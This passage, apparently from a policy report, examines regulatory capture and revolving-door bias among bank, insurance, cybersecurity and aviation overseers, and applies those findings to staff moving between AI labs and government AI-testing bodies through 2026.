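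The economists also used online résumés to estimate how many examiners in each state went on to jobs in finance. States with more lenient examiners had fewer of these moves, the opposite of what would be expected if examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of such jobs. The gap between state and federal ratings was about a quarter smaller where moves to finance were one standard deviation more common. It was also smaller where state examiners had more experience and where states spent more of their budgets on training. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a lack of skill and a wish to protect the local economy explained the leniency better than the revolving door did.

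The rotation is strong evidence that state and federal examiners judged the same banks differently. It is much weaker evidence about careers, because the schedule determined which agency examined each bank, not which examiners had better career prospects. The résumé result is an ordinary comparison between states, and a state with a thriving financial sector may have both more jobs for former examiners and healthier banks that need less protection. Statewide averages, like the totals that Lucca and colleagues used, can't show whether an examiner favored the bank that later hired them.

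### Insurance commissioners and stricter exit laws

In *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, Tenekedjieva (2021) tested the effect of career prospects more directly. Each American state has an insurance commissioner who must examine an insurer's finances about once every five years, can choose to do so more often, and decides what to do about the findings. Of the 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018, 37% went on to work in the insurance industry.

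These commissioners carried out 9% fewer examinations per year in office than the others. Better targeting of troubled insurers does not seem to explain the gap, because they were 13.6% less likely to order an examination ahead of schedule and reacted less when an insurer's capital fell. Their examinations were also 7% less likely to end with the insurer having to correct its published accounts. The difference was larger for big insurers, which are the most likely future employers. The commissioners did not make up for this with other penalties.

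During the 2008 financial crisis, life insurers in states with such commissioners overstated their capital by as much as 10%, apparently as a result of the leniency. An earlier study of car insurance, Grace and Phillips's *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes* (2008), found that prices were slightly higher under regulators who later joined the industry.

Shortly before leaving office, insurance commissioners who went on to work in the industry examined more insurers than before, but the results remained mild. Tenekedjieva interprets this to mean that they used the examinations to introduce themselves to possible employers, while insurers were glad to finish an examination before a tougher successor arrived. Judged only by the number of examinations, these commissioners would seem to have become stricter. The number of tests an AI evaluator runs could be misleading in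 the same way.

Tenekedjieva found 14 changes, in 12 states between 2000 and 2017, to laws that limit the jobs insurance commissioners can take after leaving office. If commissioners are lenient to please future employers, a stricter law should make leniency less worthwhile. But those who leave for industry may simply like the industry and dislike strict regulation, in which case the law should not change how they treat insurers. After the laws became stricter, commissioners who later joined the industry examined insurers more often. They were also more likely to require corrections after early examinations and examinations of potential employers.

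This is the best evidence here that the prospect of an industry job causes leniency, because the change appeared where the hope of a job should matter most. It still has weaknesses. A scandal might lead legislators to tighten the law and also make commissioners more careful. A stricter law might also deter the commissioners who were keenest on an industry job, so those who joined the industry afterward may have differed from those who joined before. And commissioners run their agencies, so they have much more freedom to be lenient than a junior evaluator does.

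### Federal employees just below the salary threshold

Some federal restrictions on later employment apply only to people whose base salary is above a set amount. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (*Closing the Revolving Door*, 2023) used payroll data on 22 million federal employees to see whether people tried to stay below it. Suppose a restriction begins at $150,000, and about 100 employees would normally fall into each $1,000 band around that figure. If 130 are in the band just below and 70 in the band just above, about 30 seem to have gone without a raise to avoid the restriction.

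The economists found more officials than expected just below the real threshold, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers, where a former official is likely to be most useful to a company. So some officials gave up pay while in office to keep their freedom to leave. This alone doesn't show that they did their work differently. The evidence for that comes from a separate comparison by the same economists, which Emery and Faccio summarize. Officials who later left for the private sector had issued fewer regulations than those who stayed, and their regulations cost less to comply with. This may reflect favoritism toward industry or better rulemaking.

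The economists also predicted what would happen if the government changed the restrictions. According to *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary from Drexel University's LeBow business school, removing them all would increase leniency by almost 3% and reduce companies' compliance costs by about $340 million a year. The supply of people willing to work for the government would rise by only 0.07%, while tightening the restrictions would reduce it by 0.14%. None of these figures comes from observing an actual change in the law.

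According to Chicago Booth, Kempf has warned that cooling-off periods for financial regulators might be harmful because they limit employment opportunities. The estimates suggest that the effect on recruitment would be tiny for the federal workforce as a whole. Those estimates are less reassuring for AI evaluators, who have a small number of highly paid alternatives, many at the companies they test. A tiny average effect on a workforce of millions could hide a serious loss to a specialized office, especially if the most capable people left first. Nobody has measured how cooling-off periods affect the recruitment of AI evaluators.

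### How well cooling-off periods work

The insurance study suggests that cooling-off periods can make officials stricter, but officials also find ways around them. PoliSciData, a website on political research, summarizes a study of congressional staff after a law restricted lobbying by those who had earned above a certain salary. Staff moved disproportionately into jobs that paid below the threshold. Those who did were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists, and they brought in more revenue early in their lobbying careers.

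Officials can also leave before a stricter rule begins. Florida's insurance commissioner, David Altmaier, left office on December 28, 2022, days before a new law on lobbying by former officials took effect, and then joined a lobbying firm. Consumer Federation of America (2023), an advocacy group, attributed the timing to the law. One case doesn't show how common this is, but announcing a restriction well in advance gives officials a reason to leave early.

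A cooling-off period is also unlikely to work if it restricts the wrong activity. Federal law mainly limits former employees' attempts to influence the officials they used to work with, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. That makes a former official less valuable as a lobbyist, but it does much less to stop a company from rewarding past leniency with a job that involves no contact with the government. An AI lab, for example, could hire a former evaluator to test models or design safeguards. A ban on contact would therefore weaken the evaluator's motive for leniency less than a ban on working for companies they had recently assessed, though the employment ban would also be more likely to deter good people from becoming evaluators.

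The fourteen changes in insurance law are too few to show how long a ban on later jobs should last. Any such ban would also leave unchanged the loyalties of people who arrive from industry and the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found. To deal with those, an agency would have to change who assesses which company, or have someone else check the work.

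## Case reports of overseers working inside or alongside industry

Statistical studies can show that an assessor's judgments changed, but they rarely show who persuaded whom, or how. Three arrangements left fuller records: bank examiners who worked inside the banks, a cybersecurity board on which company experts sat beside officials, and engineers who checked their own employer's aircraft on the government's behalf. AI labs and governments now combine their staff in similar ways. All three records exist because of a disaster or a dispute, so they can show how bias gets into an assessment but not how often.

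### Examiners with desks inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest banks in the United States and has for years stationed examiners inside them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim could question anyone, provided his findings stayed secret. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, his 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses and managers who watered down findings to reach a consensus. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused.

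Beim attributed some of the deference to a natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. He also described friction between the "relationship" teams, which controlled access to a bank, and the risk specialists, who felt shut out. Either could cause deference even if no one wanted a job at the bank. Beim had been a Wall Street banker in the 1980s, but his report embarrassed the officials who had commissioned it.

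The report rests on interviews with dozens of employees who were looking back on a disaster and had reason to blame the culture or their superiors. Beim also had no comparison with a supervisor that was less deferential than the New York Fed. Still, many employees described the same problem in confidence, and they had little to gain from making it up. Beim gave Dudley the report as a draft, expecting him to ask for changes, but never heard from him about it. The commission investigating the crisis made the report public in 2011, among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed it.

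Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in compliance at Citigroup and other banks for 13 years. It placed her inside Goldman Sachs and fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio program This American Life made the recordings public in September 2014.

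Many of the recordings concern a deal in January 2012 between Goldman and Banco Santander, a Spanish bank. Goldman took temporary charge of shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a fee of about $40 million, which made Santander's capital look stronger. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady." The New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers the New York Fed didn't have. After a meeting with Goldman about the deal, one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in the future, even though the law already obliged Goldman to hand over whatever the examiners requested.

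Segarra's firing followed a dispute over whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not. The Goldman executive responsible for conflicts had told her that the bank had not defined the term, and specialists stationed at other banks agreed in April 2012 that Goldman's policies fell short. The next month, a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva then pressed Segarra to drop her conclusion and say instead that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" that needed dramatic improvement. Segarra offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. A week later Silva fired her, saying the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to substitute her own judgment for everyone else's.

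The New York Fed said it fired Segarra purely for her performance, and it rejected the allegations about its integrity. Goldman called her claim about the policy plainly wrong and noted that she had applied for jobs there without success. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and on the recordings she sometimes interrupts her bosses. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the facts didn't fit the law she had sued under, and did not decide whether the firing was retaliation. ProPublica had two former examiners review the code of conduct, and they said it didn't meet the Fed's guidance.

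The recordings are strong evidence that a manager pressed an examiner to soften a finding before it went on the record. They are weaker evidence that the finding was right, since both sides agreed that Goldman's policies were inadequate but disagreed about whether they counted as a policy at all. Segarra also chose what to record. She had long experience in banking and was the tougher of the two, while Silva had joined the New York Fed as a law clerk in 1992. That fits the expertise hypothesis better than Jabotinsky's prediction that people from industry will favor it, but two people are too few to decide between them.

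### Protections that the Fed added later

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) examined how the Federal Reserve responded to such criticism. The Fed's regional banks rotated supervisory team managers every five years and were moving staff out of the banks they supervised to reduce the risk that examiners would adopt a bank's outlook. Teams also had to defend their findings before a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve System. "Horizontal" examinations, in which one team studies the same issue at several banks, let examiners compare banks with one another.

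The auditors found that the Fed knew too little about where its examiners went. Of the 143 New York examiners in the program for the largest firms who left between 2011 and mid-2016, 69 went into finance or to law and consulting firms that serve it, and half of them joined a firm in the same program. Another 54 did not name a new employer, so the share who took such jobs was between 48% and 86%.

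This gap weakened one of the Fed's more promising safeguards. When an examiner leaves for a bank they examined during their last year, Fed policy requires a review of that year's work. Reviewers look for leniency toward the hiring firm, the kind that studies of patent examiners and credit analysts found. But they need to know where the examiner has gone. By September 2024, GAO was satisfied that the Fed was recording departing employees' new employers when the employees chose to disclose them.

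A separate rule bars senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leaving if they led its supervision for at least two months of their final year. In 2017 the rule did not cover people who led horizontal examinations, which review several banks at once, although the Fed was increasingly relying on them. A similar rule for AI would not cover an evaluator who runs the same test on every lab's models.

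GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, lacked some of these protections. At two of the four institutions whose examiners GAO interviewed on this point, examiners said that managers had changed or deleted important findings without consulting them. One examiner learned of a deletion only from the final report, as it was going to the bank. Overruling an examiner can also make an assessment harsher. Examiners at another institution said that management had added a violation without supporting evidence.

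The FDIC objected that GAO was relying on the accounts of individual examiners. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity because they feared retaliation, so FDIC managers couldn't answer the specific allegations. The agencies also disagreed about case managers, who oversee a bank's supervision from a regional office and don't have to rotate. The FDIC considers them a defense against capture because they check the examiners' work, but GAO saw a risk that case managers would also grow close to a bank. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed strengthening bank supervision among the areas that needed urgent attention.

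Rotation does not help when a supervisor notices a problem but is slow to act. The Federal Reserve identified many weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed risk and began an informal enforcement action in July 2022, but had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023. GAO thought the lack of enforceable rules on risk management may have contributed to the delay. These measures also don't stop information from leaking through friendships. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* mentions a former Goldman employee who had also worked at the New York Fed and admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend there. Goldman could benefit from the documents without any examiner softening a finding.

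### Company experts on the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacking incidents. Senior officials sat on it alongside security experts from companies and research groups, who served part-time. Robert Silvers, a Homeland Security official, was the chair, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was the deputy chair. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

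Its best-known report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), concerned hackers linked to China who had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that let them forge the credentials Microsoft's systems accept as proof of identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the intrusion. In 2021, it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage, and it had no automatic system to take over.

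The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticized the company for leaving online an inaccurate explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft published the explanation in September 2023 and told the board in November that it was wrong, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

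Google competes with Microsoft in email and cloud computing, so Adkins recused herself from the review. The acting deputy chair was Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and left it in 2020. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem cited in the report. He also said that a board reviewing a company should not include people who work for its competitors.

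The objection has some force, because competitors still had influence over the review after a competitor's employee was recused. The board had compared Microsoft's practices with those of other cloud providers and found that the others used protections Microsoft lacked. The comparison was useful, but it came partly from companies that stood to gain from a harsh verdict. Google cited the report in its marketing within weeks.

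However, the main criticisms rest on facts that don't depend on who was judging. The key was old, Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys, and the false explanation stayed online for months. Microsoft also accepted the findings, which further supports them, though a company that sells heavily to the government has reasons not to argue with a government board. To find out whether competition made the report harsher, a researcher would need the same board's review of a company that didn't compete with its members' employers, but no such review exists. The board completed only two other reviews, one on a flaw in the free software Log4j and one on a group of young hackers who had attacked many companies.

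The Microsoft report disproves the strong claim that a panel with industry members will always go easy on industry. It doesn't rule out bias against a rival, or bias in what the board chose to investigate. When President Biden created the board, he ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through a software update and exploited weaknesses in Microsoft products. The board studied Log4j instead and never reviewed SolarWinds. Officials said others had already examined the incident closely. That may be the whole explanation, but because the board wrote no report on SolarWinds, there is nothing to check for favoritism.

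At a Senate hearing in January 2024, outside experts called for the board to have full-time members and clearer rules on conflicts of interest. In January 2025, before either change was made, the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. This ended the board's investigation of a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, though the administration had not disputed any of its findings. The department's memo referred to misuse of resources and did not single out the board, and there is no good evidence that the dismissals were a response to the Microsoft report.

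### Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe in March 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking.

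Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate the review of designs and test results to manufacturers' employees, because manufacturers have far more specialists than the agency does. The FAA's acting head said in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 "authorized representatives" did this work for the FAA while on Boeing's payroll, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. They held no government posts, but their position was close to a dual role. Before 2009, such representatives dealt directly with the FAA, but after a change in the system they reported to Boeing managers.

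Two reports by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) and *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), describe how the FAA oversaw the aircraft's certification. The FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, which drew less scrutiny.

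The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached harsher conclusions in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by its Democratic majority's staff. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorized representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but that concern didn't reach the FAA either.

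The representatives had all the access an overseer could want, but much of what they knew never reached the government, partly because they were under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus model. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, so an unwelcome finding about MCAS could have been very expensive.

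Delegation is only part of the explanation, because the FAA's own employees also made decisions in Boeing's favor. FAA specialists wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cables better against debris from an exploding engine, but their managers accepted Boeing's case for leaving the design as it was. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and, knowing of this estimate, let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

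Career moves are less prominent in the record. The committee drew attention to Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA office that certified large airliners. He left in 2013 for a trade association that includes Boeing, argued there for more delegation, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. But he was outside government for most of the MAX's certification and came back after the FAA had approved it. His views may have influenced the agency's attitude to delegation before he left or its response to the first crash after he returned, but the record doesn't establish either. The representatives would have faced the same pressure if nobody had ever moved between the FAA and industry.

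Unlike the dispute about Goldman's policy, this case has an outcome that shows the assessment was wrong. But it covers only one aircraft, which investigators studied because it crashed. Boeing's representatives also worked on models with good safety records, so the case can't show how often delegated assessments fail. The reform law Congress passed in December 2020 kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in who serves as a representative and prohibited companies from interfering with the representatives' work.

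### Access, publication and the power to overrule

| Arrangement | Access gained | What happened to the findings | Who could overrule the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed examiners at Goldman | Desks inside the bank, with legal power to demand documents | Managers pressed an examiner to soften one before submission; the public learned of it from secret recordings | Fed managers and lawyers, who could also fire the examiner |
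| Cyber Safety Review Board | Voluntary interviews and documents from Microsoft and its competitors | The board published a severe report | Nobody at Microsoft; the administration could dismiss the members |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | An employee's knowledge of the design | Some never reached the FAA | Boeing managers controlled their careers; FAA managers could overrule the FAA's own specialists |

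Closer access did not produce tougher assessments. The cyber board had the weakest access of the three and wrote the harshest public report, while Boeing's representatives knew the most and passed on too little. One likely reason is that board members put their names to a published report that other experts would read, so leniency could have damaged their reputations. An examiner or a company engineer who let something pass could expect that nobody outside would find out.

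Timing is another possible explanation. It is easier to be severe about a proven failure, and the board was investigating a known intrusion, while the bank examiners and aircraft engineers had to warn of harm that might never come. Most AI evaluations take place before any harm, so in this respect they resemble bank examination and aircraft certification more than the cyber board's work. The three cases also differ in the assessors' employers, legal powers and relations with the company, and comparing only three cases cannot isolate the effect of publication.

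Assessors can be wrong, so someone has to be able to overrule them. But in the Segarra and Boeing cases, warnings could disappear before the people responsible for the final decision saw them. Segarra's offer would have avoided this, because her superiors could have rejected her conclusion but would have had to leave it on file. The Fed has since created a formal channel for examiners who disagree with their managers, and GAO wants the FDIC to document dissenting views before managers change a finding. The same rule would suit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who now have access much like an employee's at some AI labs. It would leave a record of what the evaluator first concluded and who changed it, wherever the evaluator had worked before or went next.

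## Moves between AI labs and government since 2023

Press releases and news stories have documented a few dozen moves between AI labs and government. These reports rarely mention how the person had judged the new employer before the move, so they can show who was in a position to bias an assessment, but they hardly ever show whether anyone did.

A person's job matters as much as the direction of the move. A former FBI agent who protects a lab's offices doesn't evaluate the lab's models. A former defense official who sells those models to the Pentagon may influence how former colleagues see the risks, but the Pentagon has other sources of advice. A tester who moves between a lab and a government testing body can bias the test results directly.

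### Officials who joined OpenAI and Anthropic

The table lists some of the best-documented exits. Most of the entries on Biden administration officials come from *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, which the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, published in August 2026.

| Person | Government work | Company | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute, until February 2025 | Anthropic, from 2025 | Beneficial uses of AI |
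| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), until February 2024 | OpenAI, since June 2024 | Board member |
| Katrina Mulligan | Senior Defense Department official | OpenAI | Heads national security partnerships with the government |
| Sasha Baker | Defense Department and National Security Council | OpenAI | National security policy |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the army, until September 2026 | OpenAI, since November 2026 | Advises on security uses of AI, especially by allies |
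| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Anthropic | National security policy |
| Joel Meyer | Department of Homeland Security | Anthropic | Heads work for civilian federal agencies |
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, for nearly 24 years | OpenAI, since August 2025 | Heads corporate security |

Kelly's move most resembles those of patent examiners and credit analysts, because she ran a testing body and then joined a company whose models it tested. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. She left soon after a change of president, when many of the previous administration's appointees needed new jobs, so the move is weak evidence of any earlier favoritism. To look for favoritism, a researcher would have to compare how the institute treated the two companies in her last months, ideally using later tests by people with no ties to either.

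Several of the others work on sales or policy. OpenAI announced its hiring of former Army Secretary Driscoll two months after he left the Pentagon (Rogelberg 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Emery and Faccio's data on federal contracts suggest that firms gain most from people who have only just left an agency, which would make him a valuable hire. In office, he had promoted commercial software over systems built for the military, a policy that suits AI companies. He may have had a future employer in mind, or just believed that commercial software was better. He also left after reported clashes with the defense secretary, so he may have less influence at the Pentagon than most former army secretaries. OpenAI wants him to work particularly with American allies and to explain to its teams what security institutions need.

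After Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, the company listed him as a member of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI handles risk. He was still on the board in November 2026. His experience of foreign hacking could make the company more careful. Officials who once served under him may also take OpenAI's views more seriously than those of a company they don't know, a kind of influence Kwak called cultural capture.

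The security hires have the least to do with assessing models. Constantin (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Both companies are trying to keep out foreign spies. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs and that foreign states could pressure employees after they join. Former counterintelligence officers may well judge such threats better than engineers, though their careers may also incline them to suspect spying where there is none. Such a bias would affect assessments of foreign threats much more than tests of a model's abilities.

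Both labs have also hired people who worked for President Trump. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February of that year. Anthropic's British recruits include Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain founded its testing institute and now advises the company, and Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency until September 2026.

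### A count of former Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) comes closest to a systematic count. On August 3, 2026, it listed 98 former senior officials who had gone to work in the AI industry. Nine days later, the group put the total at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

The researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority from titles and responsibilities, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. The search could have missed people who keep a low profile, so the true number is probably higher.

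However, the group counts chipmakers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms that invest in AI, and consulting firms with AI clients as AI firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together employed 45 of the people on its list, which is less than half. The group doesn't describe any of the officials it profiles as having tested AI models. For example, two of OpenAI's recruits came from the office that subsidized American chip factories.

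The count also has no comparison group. A president fills around 4,000 political posts, many of them more than once in a term, so a hundred people is a small share of those who served. Judging whether AI companies hired unusually many would require figures for similar officials who joined banks, law firms or universities, and for officials from other administrations who joined AI companies. The AI industry was also growing very fast and hiring people of all kinds. The project counts only Biden's staff because it wants a future Democratic administration not to give senior posts to the people it counted, especially posts dealing with AI policy or purchasing. It acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, and those people had less reason to court AI companies while in office.

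Hiring is only one way for companies to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, nine the control of information, seven the industry's prestige, and seven its influence over the media. The revolving door was not among these six most common answers. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

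The study is useful as a record of informed opinion, but it came before most of the moves described here and didn't measure the effect of any of them. It also dealt with regulation in general, though agenda-setting could still affect testing bodies. A lab that persuades a government to worry about biological weapons rather than fraud has influenced what the government tests for, even if it hasn't changed any scores.

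### Lab researchers and seconded experts in government

Fewer people move from labs into government than the other way, but their jobs more often involve testing. UK AISI recruited several of its leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI has tried to hire people with similar skills. In December 2025 it was looking for experts, some through collaborations with nonprofits, to help with 17 tasks the administration had given it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

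A job notice for a CAISI evaluator shows that such work can be temporary. NIST was hiring under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The agency could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It could also require a trial year, after which the job would end unless officials certified in writing that keeping the employee was in the public interest. An evaluator on these terms has a reason to please superiors during the trial year and to think about the next employer before the appointment ends. Permanent posts would reduce both pressures.

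The center also has to stay on good terms with the companies. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Evaluators who regularly arrange access with a lab's staff may become reluctant to disappoint them, even if they would never work there. Beim found similar reluctance among bank examiners.

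The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser, used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university. Nearly all the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

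Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz argued that large AI companies were using such fellows to influence policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule, had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and throughout his career had wanted the United States to lead in AI.

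Buchanan's tie is much weaker than a former employee's because it runs through a university center and the center's donor to one of the donor's investments. As the Examiner points out, Moskovitz may have funded people who already held these views. That would still give one donor's preferences more weight in government, but it would not be bias in the sense of a tie changing someone's judgment.

### Why Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI

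People can also lose a government post because of their experience at a lab. Collin Burns was CAISI's intended leader for a few days in April 2026 before he was removed, though published accounts differ on who removed him and why.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign over his time at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's summary. In the Commerce Department's account, which Mitchell published in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. The Daily Signal's story originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but the site later changed the wording.

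Both accounts could be partly true, because an official can start a job before the paperwork is finished. The Associated Press later reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's director had been "hired and then fired within days", which is closer to the Post's version.

The Post's explanation of the motive also seems more likely. In April, a department spokesman said Fall would bring the scientific leadership the center needed. Fall resigned three months later, and a Commerce official then said his appointment had always been temporary, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. If so, giving up Burns for a temporary head would make more sense if Burns had suddenly become unacceptable to the department, and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic is an obvious reason. The department may also have changed its story about Fall to make his exit less embarrassing. In November, the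 center still had no permanent head.

If the Post is right about the motive, the remaining staff have reason to avoid praising Anthropic. There is a little evidence that this didn't stop them from doing so. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models over their hacking abilities, and lifted them about two weeks later. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But this is the company's description of the center's opinion, and the company has reason to quote the most flattering part.

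Removing people with ties to a disfavored company would also affect whom the center can hire. If researchers from Anthropic stop applying while those from other labs continue, the staff will know the other companies better and have more friends there. Even if every evaluator were fair, the center would understand some labs' models better than others.

### Paul Christiano at OpenAI and CAISI

Paul Christiano has moved in both directions. He led research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He also had ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. According to Financial News, he belonged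 to the trust that helps oversee Anthropic until he joined the government. In the mid-2010s, he had shared a home with Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive.

Some of the early opposition to him concerned effective altruism and had little to do with his employers. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported resistance inside the agency to hiring someone linked to the movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. People who share that worry may give higher risk estimates for every lab's models, which is a different bias from favoring OpenAI or Anthropic.

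On September 9, 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Reports differed on whether he had left government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government job in the past tense. Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but remained an adviser at a Commerce Department safety office. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI and set out what he would do to avoid conflicts of interest, so he still had a government role at least when he joined the board.

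The foundation also said that Christiano would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, while Axios reported that he would join it as a director. Either way, he in effect has a role in both organizations, because the foundation, a charity, controls the company and owns a large stake in it, and he sits on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI.

In his government job, Christiano will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. This is much better designed than a recusal covering only OpenAI, because a harsh report on a competitor could help OpenAI as much as a mild report on its own model. But it also prevents one of the government's most experienced evaluators from doing the work he was best qualified to do.

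Recusal has little effect on what he already knows. As a government evaluator, he may have learned how CAISI designs its tests and where competitors' unreleased models were weak. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose companies' trade secrets, but he would still remember which tests were revealing. That knowledge could help OpenAI make its models safer, or help those models pass government tests without becoming safer.

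The recusal also can't undo any influence the prospect of the job had on his earlier work. Neither the foundation nor Christiano has said when they began to discuss the board seat. The date would help researchers decide which of his evaluations, if any, to recheck.

On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, in which he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behavior and results they can verify.

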